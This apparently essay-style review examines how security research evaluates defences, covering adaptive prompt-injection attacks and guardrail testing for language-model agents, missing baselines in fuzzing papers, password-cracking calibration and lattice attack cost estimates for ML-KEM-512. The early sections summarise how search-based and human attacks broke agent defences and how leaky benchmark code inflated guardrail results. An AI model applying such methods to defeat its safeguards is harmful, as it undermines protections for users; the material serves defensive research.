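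Authors can satisfy both sides by stating whether they claim that a defence stops attacks or only makes them take more effort. If they claim only the latter, they should show how the success rate rises with the number of queries, as Nasr and colleagues do for search and for their human testers. Authors who claim that a defence stops attacks have no good reason to limit the attacker to 80 attempts.

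### Are defences judged too strictly?

Zhang (2026) thinks, in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, that researchers already ask too much of defences compared with attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work on many models and withstand adaptive attackers without making the system slow or unhelpful. Zhang argues this discourages people from working on defences.

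To show the imbalance, Zhang classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. These counts measure what researchers write about, or what the reviews cite, but not how strictly anyone judges the papers. The balance also varies by topic. The review of jailbreak guardrails cites 58 defence papers and 35 attack papers, which Zhang attributes to guardrails being a type of defence.

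Defence papers face a stricter standard than attack papers because of what they claim. One working attack is enough to prove an attack paper right and a defence paper wrong. Authors who find this unfair can claim less. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are worth using because they block some unsophisticated attacks. A paper could support that claim with modest tests, and the claim would remain true after somebody found a better attack.

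Reviewers also probably do not apply the strict standard very often. At least five of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had appeared at leading conferences.

However, Zhang's complaint about favourable conditions partly applies to Nasr and colleagues. Their search attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score, which many real attackers could not see. They also counted an attack as successful even if the agent failed to do what the user had asked, although a user might then notice that something was wrong. These choices are sensible for finding out whether a defence can fail, but less suitable for estimating how often it would fail in use, so readers should not treat a 96% success rate as a forecast.

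### When the defence gets credit for someone else's work

A stronger attack would not reveal every flaw in an evaluation. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails, separate programs that screen requests before they reach a model. When a protected system refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself refused. Most papers report only total refusals and credit them all to the guardrail.

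The two are easy to count separately, because a guardrail that blocks a request returns a fixed message and the model never answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for one text-only guardrail in front of two open models, with 100 disguised harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise. In a typical case, the guardrail blocked 28 requests and the model refused another 34, so the guardrail's share was

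28 / (28 + 34) ≈ 45%.

The share of harmful requests that the guardrail caught fell to 0% when they arrived as pictures, because it had no text to examine. The share rose to 99% when the testers let the guardrail read the original requests instead of the attacker's disguised versions.

Some published evaluations let the guardrail read the original request, which a real guardrail could not do because the attacker's disguise is meant to hide it. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the released code for one defence, which stores the attacker's text and the original request in a single field. They found the same weakness in four other testing programs and in the benchmark itself. Researchers who faithfully reuse such code can unknowingly give the defence this advantage.

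In its best measured result, one defence reduced attack success by 63 percentage points. When Zhang and colleagues let the defence read only what the attacker had sent, that reduction shrank to 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Under this restriction, the defence still showed a real benefit of 15 to 27 points in three of seven combinations of model and attack, but no real benefit in the other four.

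A better disguise would not have exposed this error, because the defence received the undisguised text. Researchers can find it by checking what each part of the system receives during the test. They should also run the model without the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did with GPT-5 Mini, and count the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's. Neither step needs a large budget, and counting the refusals needs no new queries if they have kept the responses.

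### What a small group can do

Few university groups can pay for a competition with 500 people. But Nasr and colleagues recommend two things that most groups can manage.

Researchers who propose a defence should spend some time trying to break it by hand. They know the design better than anyone and are often best placed to see where it might fail. Reporting who tried, for how long and how many times would help readers, because "we could not break it" means little if the attempt took ten minutes.

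Researchers should also make their defence easy for others to attack by releasing the code and providing a simple way to type in an input and see the output. Chen and colleagues released their trained models as well as their code. *PIArena* (2026) describes a shared platform where researchers can plug in a defence and run existing attacks and benchmarks against it. The platform's own adaptive attack did much better than static ones against nearly all the defences tried. A group that submits its defence to such a platform can find the obvious failures before others do.

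Automated search can also take fewer queries than GCG. Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios with at most 800 queries each, so testing one defence on one model took at most 64,000 queries, a quarter of what GCG uses for a single suffix. The saving in money is smaller, because each query runs a whole agent and a second model has to write the attacks. But search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a group could set a much lower limit and the attack would be only slightly weaker.

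Even a few extra rounds of attack can change a result. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first attempt, but 8.3–19.0% of the time after 15 rounds in which the attacker could see the earlier responses. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best single model. A group that can run only a small test should therefore use more than one attacker and let each learn from its failures.

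## Fuzzing: relevant tools missing from the comparison

Fuzzing finds bugs in a program by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A paper that presents a new fuzzing tool, or *fuzzer*, usually has to show that the tool beats older ones, but there are far too many to run them all. Reviews of many such papers provide an estimate of how often the comparison leaves out a fuzzer that should have been included.

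### How researchers score a fuzzer

Most modern fuzzers follow the same procedure, which Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out roughly as follows:

1. Start with one or more sample inputs, called *seeds*, such as a small image file.
2. Pick an input and change it, for example by flipping some of its bits.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record what happens.
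4. Keep the input for further changes if it caused something new, then return to step 2.

In step 4, "something new" often means that the input made the program run code that no earlier input had reached. A fuzzer's *coverage* is the amount of code that its inputs reach. AFL popularised this kind of feedback and is still the most common starting point for new tools.

Fuzzers exist to find bugs, so the number of bugs found is the obvious score. But good test programs with known bugs are scarce, whereas researchers can measure coverage, meaning how much of the code a fuzzer runs, on almost any program. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, although it may run faulty code many times without triggering the bug. Most papers therefore report coverage, bugs or both.

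Counting crashes is less reliable, because many inputs can trigger the same bug. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 inputs that crashed one program and were distinct by AFL's rule, but nine patches fixed all of the crashes.

### One paper in five

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, identified 289 fuzzing papers from seven leading security and software-engineering conferences between 2018 and 2023, and reviewed a random 150 of them. Thirty papers (20%) left out at least one relevant state-of-the-art fuzzer. Four more (3%) did not compare the new fuzzer with the tool it was built on, so readers could not tell what the changes had achieved.

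On average, a paper compared its fuzzer with 3.2 others. The most common choice was AFL, used in 53 papers. Only three of the fuzzers introduced in the 150 papers were used for comparison in more than five later ones. Authors who can't run many old tools could at least run AFL++, a maintained successor to AFL that includes several published techniques. Only 14 papers compared their fuzzer with AFL++, though many of the others appeared before it was well known.

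The 20% figure depends on what counts as relevant. Schloegel and colleagues decided this case by case as they read, because authors can have good reasons to depart from the usual advice. They give no written criterion for relevance and no measure of how often reviewers agreed. Several of them build fuzzers and know the rival tools well, which is a reason to take the figure seriously, but another group of experts could judge relevance differently.

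Sampling error matters less. They reviewed about half of the 289 papers they had identified, so if their judgements were right, the share among all of them is probably between 16% and 24%. The figure includes both papers that explained an omission and papers that did not.

Authors can also run a rival but give it less to work with. Schloegel and colleagues found unequal computing resources in eight papers (5%):

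- Four gave the new fuzzer extra time to analyse the program or prepare its seeds before the clock started.
- Two gave the fuzzers different numbers of processor cores, and in one of these the new fuzzer had twice as many.
- One gave every fuzzer the same number of program runs instead of the same time, which favours slow fuzzers.
- One gave more resources to an existing tool, which could not have flattered the new one.

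The true share may be higher, because the reviewers could not tell how another 23 papers divided the resources. The reviewers also did not try to measure manual work, such as hours spent tuning one fuzzer but not another.

### Two days of computing, and an unknown amount of labour

Computing time is seldom a good reason to leave out a fuzzer that works. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs of 24 hours on each test program, and the average paper uses 8.9 programs. If each run uses one core, adding a rival takes about

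10 × 24 × 8.9 ≈ 2,100 core-hours.

A server with 52 cores, like one of theirs, could finish this in two days.

Getting the rival tool to work can take much longer, as researchers who rebuilt defences for image classifiers also found. About three-quarters of the 289 papers came with code, but published code does not always run. Schloegel and colleagues ran into several kinds of problems when they tried to reproduce parts of eight papers.

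The published code for SoFi, which tests the JavaScript engines in web browsers, lacked crucial parts. Its authors had promised to release them after tidying up, but did not answer emails asking for access. Firm-AFL, which tests the built-in software of devices such as routers, came with prebuilt program files, but its source code would not build. Schloegel and colleagues got nine of its eleven test programs running, though one ran only with the older tool used for comparison.

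The obstacle with MemLock was a setting that its paper did not mention. MemLock looks for bugs that exhaust a program's memory, and for one test program its code lowered the limit on the *stack*, an area of working memory. With the normal limit, MemLock did not find the crashes that the paper reported for that program. A later team that followed the paper alone would have got a poor result and might have blamed its own installation.

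All eight papers had caught the reviewers' attention because of how their evaluations were designed or run. The problems are therefore examples of what can go wrong, and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Two claims tested again

The DARWIN paper won a distinguished paper award at NDSS, a leading security conference, in 2023. DARWIN uses an evolutionary method to learn which kinds of change to an input work best on a given program. The paper reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 test programs. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24-hour runs instead of six-hour ones, DARWIN had a clear lead on only 4 of 18. They say they could not reproduce the six-hour results either. DARWIN still ranked above its two rivals overall, but by less than the paper had claimed.

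One of those rivals, MOpt, did badly in the original paper but not in the new test. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the version adapted for the DARWIN paper could make too few kinds of change to its test inputs. They could not check, because that version had not been released. If they are right, it was too weak to be a meaningful baseline, like the untuned versions of DP-SGD in the privacy papers.

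The original evaluation also lacked a comparison that would isolate the effect of the new idea. Schloegel and colleagues built a copy of DARWIN that replaced the evolved preferences with random ones, changed at regular intervals, and found no statistically significant difference between the two. The evolutionary method may still help a little, but the paper's results do not show this. Nobody had published the random version, so it was not an omitted baseline in the strict sense. Still, DARWIN's developers were best placed to build it, since they had the code and needed to change only one part.

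FuzzJIT tests the part of browsers' JavaScript engines that turns code into faster machine instructions while a page runs. The FuzzJIT paper compared the tool with Fuzzilli, an established fuzzer for these engines, and reported that FuzzJIT reached more code and that far more of the JavaScript programs it generated ran without an error. The table lists these figures beside those from the new test.

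| Engine | Coverage compared with Fuzzilli, reported | Same, new test | FuzzJIT programs without an error, reported | Same, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScriptCore | +33% | −2% | 90% | 66% |
| V8 | +21% | −3% | 97% | 64% |
| SpiderMonkey | +16% | −12% | 93% | 64% |

Schloegel and colleagues suspect that the FuzzJIT paper compared its tool with an outdated version of Fuzzilli, although the tool itself was built on a newer one. This might explain the coverage figures, but it can't explain the last two columns, which concern FuzzJIT alone, so something else must also have differed between the tests. The FuzzJIT team did not reply to a request for help.

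Two of the researchers who ran the new test, Bernhard and Holz, also co-wrote the Fuzzilli paper. The team published its materials, so an independent group could check the result, which would be worth doing.

### Counts from other fields

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers from 2012 to 2018 and found problems in every evaluation. Fourteen papers compared their tool with AFL, and three named no baseline. The review didn't record which tools each paper should have compared against, so the two fuzzing reviews can't show whether omissions became more or less common after 2018.

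*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* covers 30 papers that use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malicious software. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common flaws, including missing or limited baselines, and a third helped settle disputes. The reviewers' agreement before discussion was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so their judgements are easier to trust than those in the 2024 fuzzing review. Each flaw affected at least 17% of the papers, and the baseline flaw is not among the five listed as affecting more than half.

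The reviewers also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 replied. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the ten flaws, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings. They considered three of the flaws easy to avoid, but weak baselines were not among them. The replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers, and authors who disliked the criticism may have been less willing to answer.

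The same study ran two simple baselines against published systems. One of these systems, Kitsune, uses a group of neural networks to spot attacks in network traffic. The study compared it with a rule that raised an alarm whenever the number of packets in a ten-second window was far outside the normal range. On traffic from one simulated infection, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. The rule would probably miss a less conspicuous attack, but its success shows that this test was too easy to justify a more complex system.

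A simpler method also outperformed VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, VulDeePecker found 81.8% of the vulnerable pieces of code, while a standard linear classifier with a model 18 times smaller found 96.3%.

*Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer, 2026) reviewed 83 papers on *side-channel attacks* that exploit the design of processors. In such an attack, one program learns another's secrets from effects on hardware that they share, for example by timing its own reads from memory. One researcher assessed each paper and another checked the assessment. They gave the papers' authors the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

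Fifteen papers claimed to get past existing defenses. Fourteen tested this claim properly, and one tested it against only some of the defenses. Authors may be careful here because such a claim is often a main selling point and reviewers know to ask for the test. These fifteen don't include papers that ignored a relevant defense without claiming to defeat it.

Comparisons with earlier attacks were much worse. Of the 81 papers that could have made one, 29 made none and 27 made only a partial one. Of the 52 papers to which the question of fairness applied, 35 made an unfair comparison, mostly by quoting figures that other teams had measured on different hardware or under different conditions. Fayolle and colleagues think an unfair comparison may be worse than none, because it can make a new attack look better when only the hardware has changed.

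Half of the papers came with no code, and another quarter with only part of it, so a fair comparison often means reimplementing someone else's attack. Fayolle and colleagues advise authors who can't do this to state the limits of their comparison and not to report only favourable figures. They did not count two unfair comparisons as flaws, because the authors had openly acknowledged the problem.

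| Review | Papers assessed | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schloegel and colleagues | 150 | Left out a relevant fuzzer | 20% |
| Schloegel and colleagues | 150 | Left out the tool they had built on | 3% |
| Klees and colleagues | 32 | Named no baseline | 9% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 81 | Made no comparison with earlier work | 36% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 52 | Made an unfair comparison | 67% |
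| Fayolle and colleagues | 15 | Claimed to beat protective measures without testing them all | 7% |

The reviewers counted different things, so these shares can't be used to rank the fields by quality. A paper that compared its method with one weak rival could be among the 20% in fuzzing but would not be among the 36% in side channels.

The language-model studies described earlier do not give a comparable figure. Nasr and colleagues selected their twelve defences instead of sampling them at random, and Zhang counted papers on attacks and defences without checking which baselines the papers left out.

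### From a missing rival to a wrong result

The fuzzing count tells a reviewer that missing rivals are common enough to check for every time. It can't tell a reader whether a particular paper's conclusion is wrong. Schloegel and colleagues did not run the missing fuzzers for all 30 papers, so nobody knows how many of the new tools would have lost. If q is the share of those papers in which the missing rival would have changed the conclusion, then the share of all papers affected is

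0.20 × q,

which could be anything from 0% to 20%.

A paper can also include every relevant rival and still mislead. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it, on a small program called nm. When both started from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs and AFL found 448. When they started from a small valid file, the medians were 24 and 23. With three sample files as seeds, AFLFast led 4 to 0 after six hours, but AFL led 14 to 8 after a full day. An author could have reported any of these results, and a reviewer checking only for missing rivals would have found nothing wrong.

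Someone could estimate q by drawing ten of the 30 papers at random and running each new fuzzer alongside the rival missing from its comparison. With ten runs per program, this would take about four days per paper on a 52-core server, or forty days in total, plus the work of getting twenty fuzzers running. Ten papers would give only a rough estimate, but they would show whether the missing rivals usually or hardly ever matter.

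## Password strength: a cheap substitute checked against professional crackers

Password researchers usually measure how hard passwords are to guess by running freely available programs, although the attackers they worry about are skilled people who adapt as they go. To test this substitute, *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability* (Ur, Segreti and colleagues, 2015) compared the results of four automated methods with those of a professional cracking firm hired for the study. No single method matched the firm, but the four together came close.

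### Guess numbers

A well-designed website stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Someone who steals the database can hash one guess after another and look for a match, without a login page limiting the number of attempts. If the site used a fast hash function, the attacker can make 10¹⁴ guesses in hours.

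A password's *guess number* is its position in the attacker's list of guesses. Researchers stop at some cutoff and record the remaining passwords as not guessed.

The guess number depends on the list as well as the password. John the Ripper, a popular cracking program, reached "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st guess, but another method failed to guess it in a trillion attempts. Researchers who used only the second method would have rated a predictable password as strong. A poor guessing method makes passwords look strong, just as a weak attack makes a defence look robust. According to Ur and colleagues, most researchers at the time used only one method, and many left it on its default settings.

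### Four automated methods and one firm

Ur and colleagues gave all four methods the same 19.4 million leaked passwords and dictionary words to work from:

- John the Ripper changes the words in a list according to rules, such as adding a digit or replacing "a" with "@". It applies one rule to the whole list before starting the next.
- Hashcat works similarly, but tries every rule on one word before moving to the next word.
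- A *probabilistic context-free grammar*, or PCFG, learns common structures and the pieces that fill them. It treats "monkey99" as six letters and two digits, and multiplies the probability of that structure by those of "monkey" and "99".
- A *Markov model* predicts each character from the five before it.

The passwords came from earlier studies in which people recruited online created them under different rules. Ur and colleagues used these because the firm, KoreLogic, would already have known any famous leaked set. As a check, they ran the four automated methods on 30,000 leaked passwords and got results similar to those for the Basic set below.

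An analyst at KoreLogic wrote new rules for each set before the attack, then wrote more after 10¹³ guesses, based on the passwords cracked by then. For the two sets with long passwords, the firm saw half of the passwords in advance and attacked the other half. The table compares KoreLogic's results after 10¹⁴ guesses with Hashcat's after at least 10¹³.

| Set | Minimum requirements | Passwords | Hashcat | Professionals |
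|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 characters | 3,062 | over 60% | not tried |
| Complex | 8 characters, with lowercase, uppercase, digit and symbol | 3,000 | 30% | 44% |
| LongBasic | 16 characters | 2,054 | over 20% | 33% |
| LongComplex | 12 characters of at least three kinds | 990 | about 20% | 33% |

Hashcat did this well only because another professional had lent the researchers 1.4 million rules. With the small rule set often used as its default, it cracked about 2% of the Complex passwords. John the Ripper cracked under 3% with its default rules and 29% after the researchers added 5,146 rules from a cracking contest. Readers therefore learn little from the statement "we ran Hashcat" unless the paper also names the rules.

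KoreLogic also attacked a separate set of 4,239 passwords under artificial limits to show where its advantage came from. Its private rules helped far more than its private word list, and the rules that analysts wrote during the attack also made a large difference. The four automated methods had no equivalent to these new rules because they do not learn from the passwords they have already cracked.

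### Taking the lowest guess number

Ur and colleagues recommend running several well-configured methods and keeping the lowest guess number for each password. If gₘ(x) is the guess number of password x under method m, the combined figure is

g(x) = min { gₘ(x) : m in the methods run }.

This follows the same logic as the per-example worst-case measure for image classifiers. Here is an example with invented numbers:

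| Password | Rules | Grammar | Markov | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gr@n1te! | 900 | not guessed | 40 million | 900 |
| Lena@2004 | not guessed | 60,000 | 3 billion | 60,000 |
| mapleriverstone | 5 billion | 200 million | 700,000 | 700,000 |

With a limit of one million guesses, each method alone cracks one password in three. Taking the lowest numbers, all three passwords fall.

The combined figure slightly understates the passwords' strength, because nobody knows in advance which method will work on each one. But an attacker can take a guess from each method in turn. With k methods, he reaches every password within k times its lowest guess number, so in the example he guesses all three within 2.1 million tries. With four methods the factor is at most four, which matters little when guess numbers run into the trillions.

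On the real passwords, combining the methods helped because they often cracked different ones. In each of the three stricter sets, 28% of the passwords cracked by any automated method were cracked by only one of them. This count excludes the Markov model, which was too slow to make enough guesses. The combined methods cracked 30% of the Complex passwords in just under 10¹¹ guesses, whereas John the Ripper needed almost 10¹² and Hashcat over 10¹³. By 10¹³ guesses, the combined methods had cracked over 40%.

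Up to about that point, the professionals never did much better than the combined figure and often did worse. Ur and colleagues therefore call the combined figure a conservative estimate of what an expert attacker can do.

### What the hired attack added

Without KoreLogic, researchers could have computed the same lowest guess numbers but would not have known whether those numbers were low enough. A fifth method might have lowered them further. The comparison with professionals gave the researchers a reason to stop at four methods. This is *calibration*, which means running the expensive attack once, on a sample, to learn how far the substitute falls short.

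The sample can be fairly small. With 3,000 passwords, a result of 44% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With the roughly 500 LongComplex passwords that KoreLogic attacked, the margin is about four points. But these margins account only for which passwords were sampled. Ur and colleagues hired one firm, and another might have done better or worse, just as the human testers of language models varied in their results.

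The calibration also holds only over a certain range. The professionals' results jumped after 10¹³ guesses, when the analyst had written the second set of rules, and they cracked about a third of the LongComplex passwords between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. Hashcat was the only automated method that went past 10¹³ on all the sets, and its results jumped far less. Someone attacking a fast hash can easily make that many guesses, so the estimate is least certain for the sites with the weakest protection. Slow hash functions such as bcrypt limit an attacker to far fewer guesses, within the range Ur and colleagues tested.

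Guess numbers also don't reflect how long each guess takes. In three days, Hashcat made 10¹⁵ guesses on a graphics card worth about $500, while the Markov model made 10¹⁰ on a server worth about $10,000. The Markov model's guesses were better, but that helps an attacker only when checking each guess is slow.

### Can one method reverse a comparison?

A company choosing between two password policies cares mainly about which is stronger. A method that underestimates the attacker equally under both would still rank the policies correctly.

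Ur and colleagues found that each of the four methods, when well configured, led to fairly similar conclusions about the four sets of passwords. The number of guesses mattered more than the choice of method. By the combined figure, LongBasic passwords were weaker than Complex ones below 10⁸ guesses, but Complex passwords were weaker after 10¹². A researcher who stopped at 10⁸ could therefore recommend the opposite policy to one who continued past 10¹², even if both used the same program.

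Default settings are riskier because they weakened the cracking programs most on the sets of passwords that had to include several kinds of character. A researcher who relied on the defaults could easily overrate a policy that requires symbols.

The methods did contradict each other on the narrower question of whether adding a digit or a capital makes a password harder to guess. Among the Basic passwords, the Markov model guessed 63% of those with one kind of character and 52% of those with two, which suggests that it does. PCFG guessed 78% and 86%, which suggests the reverse. John the Ripper found almost no difference, at 72% and 70%. In the leaked sets, PCFG again guessed a larger share of the passwords with two kinds of character. A researcher could therefore have advised users either for or against adding a digit, depending on the program.

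Results for individual passwords varied even more. For 51% of the passwords that John the Ripper or PCFG guessed, the two guess numbers differed by more than a factor of ten. This matters for password meters, which tell users whether the password they just typed is strong.

### Neural networks, a year later

A calibration can become outdated as soon as attackers get a better method. *Fast, Lean, and Accurate* (Melicher, Ur and colleagues, 2016) trained a neural network to predict the next character of a password and tested it on almost the same four sets. By 10¹⁵ guesses, the network had cracked 70% of the Complex passwords, compared with 57% for the next best method.

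Both figures are well above the professionals' 44%, but KoreLogic's figure is for a tenth as many guesses. The results for the network are also estimates, because listing just over 10¹⁰ of its guesses would have taken about 16 days. Melicher and colleagues instead drew at least a million random passwords from the model. If n is the number drawn and pᵢ the model's probability for the i-th, a password with probability p has a guess number of roughly

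Σ 1/(n · pᵢ), summed over the drawn passwords with pᵢ > p.

A password with probability pᵢ appears about n · pᵢ times in n draws, so this weighting counts each more likely password about once. The error was typically under 10%, small compared with the differences between methods.

The other methods were still useful, because taking each password's lowest guess number across all five methods worked better than using the network alone. When Melicher and colleagues enlarged the training data from 33 million to 105 million leaked passwords, the network did worse than other methods on passwords from 000webhost, a web-hosting company. Researchers who used only the network would have overestimated the strength of those passwords.

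Melicher and colleagues used the combined figure to check a substitute that needs even less computation, a compressed network that runs in a web browser. It overestimated the strength of 164 of the 3,062 Basic passwords, against 270 for the established meter zxcvbn. But they counted errors against the combined figure, so the counts leave out any password that all five methods missed but a professional would have cracked. They also ran Hashcat with only the rules that come with the program, not the expert's rules from 2015, and this may have made the standard more lenient.

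### An attacker who knows the distribution

In *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets*, Blocki and Liu (2021) argue that even the lowest guess number can seriously underestimate a real attacker. They compare guessing methods with an ideal attacker who knows exactly how common each password is and guesses the most common first.

Nobody knows the true frequencies, but researchers can use a large leak to compute a lower bound on this attacker's success. In one of their methods, Blocki and Liu set aside 25,000 random passwords from the leak, list the G most common passwords among the rest, and calculate what percentage of the 25,000 are on the list. They then subtract about one percentage point to allow for chance, which makes the bound correct with at least 99% probability.

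Within about 8.4 million guesses, each guessing method examined would crack at most 14% of the 000webhost passwords, while the ideal attacker would crack at least 39.16%. The 14% applies to each method separately, so combining them might crack more.

These results do not contradict the 2015 calibration, because the two studies used different attackers. At a few million guesses, KoreLogic was easy to match. On the LongComplex passwords, all four automated methods outperformed the firm until past 10¹³ guesses. An estimate can therefore be conservative for hired professionals and still far too low for someone who has already stolen a large sample of the same site's passwords.

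Blocki and Liu prefer the ideal attacker because policies based on it don't need revising whenever somebody invents a better cracking method. This makes sense for a large site deciding how many login attempts to allow. But their approach needs a very large sample and gives no guess number for a single password, so a password meter still has to rely on simulated guessing.

### Keeping the calibration current

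Guessing methods have continued to improve. According to *MoPE* (2025), the growing supply of leaked passwords has made probabilistic models that learn from them a dominant approach. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) report that one of their methods outperforms its best rival by 13.44% to 36.14%. Results depend on how researchers use language models, since *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) finds that these models struggle to crack passwords.

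Newer password-guessing programs do not always beat older ones. *MAYA* (2025) compares recent neural methods with older tools on eight sets of passwords. In some cases Hashcat beat every neural method except the one from 2016, although on average it did worse than the four best machine-learning methods. John the Ripper always came last, but the test used a random sample of its guesses because its rules were not sorted by usefulness. An attacker would sort them, so this result may partly reflect how the tool was configured.

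*PassGPT+* (2026) also samples from Hashcat's output, using its "built-in rule-based attack modes", and describes the result as the state of the art in rule-based cracking. In 2015, Hashcat cracked between 2% and 30% of the same passwords depending on the choice of rules, so such a baseline can make a new method look much better than it is.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with hired professionals since 2015. The professionals have had a decade to improve and can use new methods, so researchers can no longer assume that the original four methods give a conservative estimate. Adding a recent neural method would help, and if it cracks many passwords that the others miss, the old estimate understated how many passwords an attacker with that method could crack. But only another hired attack could show how the five methods compare with today's professionals. Testing the firm on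 a random sample of 1,000 passwords it had never seen would measure its success rate to within about three percentage points.

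## Encryption: attacks whose cost is calculated because they cannot be run

Nobody runs the best attack on a full-strength modern cipher, and no reviewer would ask for it. The obvious attack on AES-128, a widely used cipher, is to try all 2¹²⁸ keys, which takes about 2¹⁴³ single-bit operations. All the Bitcoin mining of 2022 took about 2¹¹¹ single-bit operations. At that rate, the search would take about 2³² (four billion) years.

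When an attack on encryption is too large to run, cryptographers calculate the computing resources it would need. They accept the result because the attack is public, a stated formula gives the resources needed at any size, and researchers test the formula by breaking smaller versions of the encryption. Readers also know that nobody has run the attack at full size, so leaving it out does not mislead them.

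### Pricing an attack on ML-KEM-512

ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. It is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it in a public competition and made it a standard in *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* (2024). Of its three sizes, ML-KEM-512 is the smallest and fastest.

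To break it, an attacker has to solve equations that are all slightly wrong. In this small example, s and t are secret whole numbers between −3 and 3. All sums are modulo 17, meaning that 17 counts as 0, 18 as 1 and so on, and each result may be off by one:

5s + 3t ≈ 12, 2s + 9t ≈ 2, 8s + 5t ≈ 1.

The answer is s = 1 and t = 2, which anyone can find by trying all 49 pairs. ML-KEM-512 has 512 unknowns and works modulo 3,329, so there are far too many combinations to try. The usual methods for solving linear equations also fail because of the errors, as Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRYPTREC*, an evaluation for Japan's cryptography review body.

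The best known attacks turn the equations into a *lattice*, a regular grid of points, here with about 1,000 dimensions. The secret corresponds to an unusually short step, or vector, from one grid point to another. The BKZ algorithm looks for short vectors by working on blocks of b dimensions at a time. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take far more computation.

The *core-SVP* estimate, named after the shortest vector problem, is the cost of solving one block. The attacker first needs the smallest b for which

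σ · √b ≤ δ^(2b − d − 1) · q^(m/d).

The left side is the expected length of the part of the secret vector that lies in the last block. The right side is the length of the vector that BKZ would otherwise have there. For ML-KEM-512, the secret numbers and errors have a standard deviation σ of about 1.22, the lattice has d = 1,025 dimensions, the attacker uses m = 512 equations, and q is 3,329. The number δ depends on b and is about 1.0039 here. With b = 405, the left side is 24.65 and the right side 24.54, so the attack fails. With b = 406, they are 24.68 and 24.77, so it should succeed. The cost of one block is then

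2^(0.292b) = 2^(0.292 × 406) ≈ 2^118.6.

The 0.292 comes from *sieving*, which collects an enormous number of lattice vectors and combines pairs of them to get shorter ones.

### What core-SVP leaves out

NIST requires ML-KEM-512 to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which takes about 2¹⁴³ bit operations. The Core-SVP estimate falls well short of that, but it doesn't count bit operations. In *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2020), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein went through the factors that Kyber's designers said Core-SVP ignored, including the number of blocks an attacker has to solve and the bit operations in each step of the attack.

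Kyber's designers later produced a fuller estimate. The table splits the difference between the two into parts, each given as a power of two.

| Change to the estimate | Effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Core-SVP, with blocks of 406 dimensions | | 118.6 |
| Blocks of 413, from a simulation of BKZ | +2.0 | 120.6 |
| A shortcut that lets the attacker sieve in 375 dimensions | −11.1 | 109.5 |
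| Work inside the sieve, counted in bit operations | +27.9 | 137.4 |
| Repeating the sieve for many blocks and sizes | +14.1 | 151.5 |

The total was about eight bits above the target, where each bit is a factor of two. The designers listed open questions that could move the estimate by up to 16 bits in either direction. In 2022, Matzov, an Israeli organisation, estimated that a newer attack needed only 2¹³⁷ bit operations. Other cryptographers doubted that this type of attack worked as described.

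None of these figures includes the work of fetching data from memory. With blocks of 406 dimensions, a sieve would have to store about 2⁸⁴ vectors, and the estimates treat reading them as almost no work.

### A record in 180 dimensions

Researchers measure how much time and memory sieving takes by running it on smaller lattices. In 2021, Ducas, Stevens and van Woerden set a record by finding a very short vector in a lattice of 180 dimensions. The computation took 51.6 days on one server with four graphics processors and 1.5 terabytes of memory.

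The 0.292 rule implies that a block of 406 dimensions takes 2^(0.292 × 226), or about 2⁶⁶, times as much work. The same server would need about 10¹⁹ years and about 2 × 10²⁶ bytes of memory. This is a very long extrapolation, to more than twice the record's dimension. The record shows that sieving works well beyond toy sizes, but it can't confirm the exact amount of work at 406 dimensions.

Smaller experiments can still correct the theory. In up to 120 dimensions, sieves needed about an eighth of the vectors that the analysis behind Kyber's fuller estimate had predicted.

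### How much does memory cost?

By late 2022, NIST accepted that ML-KEM-512 might be a few bits easier to break than AES-128 if memory use was ignored. It argued that accounting realistically for memory use more than closed the gap, adding 20 to 40 bits according to estimates by two rival design teams. The figure of 40 came from NIST's reading of the documents for NTRU Prime, which Bernstein had co-designed. NIST had already chosen Kyber over NTRU Prime, so both NIST and Bernstein had a stake in the argument.

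Bernstein (2023), in *Re: Kyber security level?*, accused NIST of a calculation error. His argument was that the cost of computing and the cost of fetching data add up within each step of an attack. Suppose an attack has 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and each needs 2²⁰ bit operations of computing and memory access that costs as much as another 2³⁰. The total is

2¹⁰⁰ × (2²⁰ + 2³⁰) ≈ 2¹³⁰.

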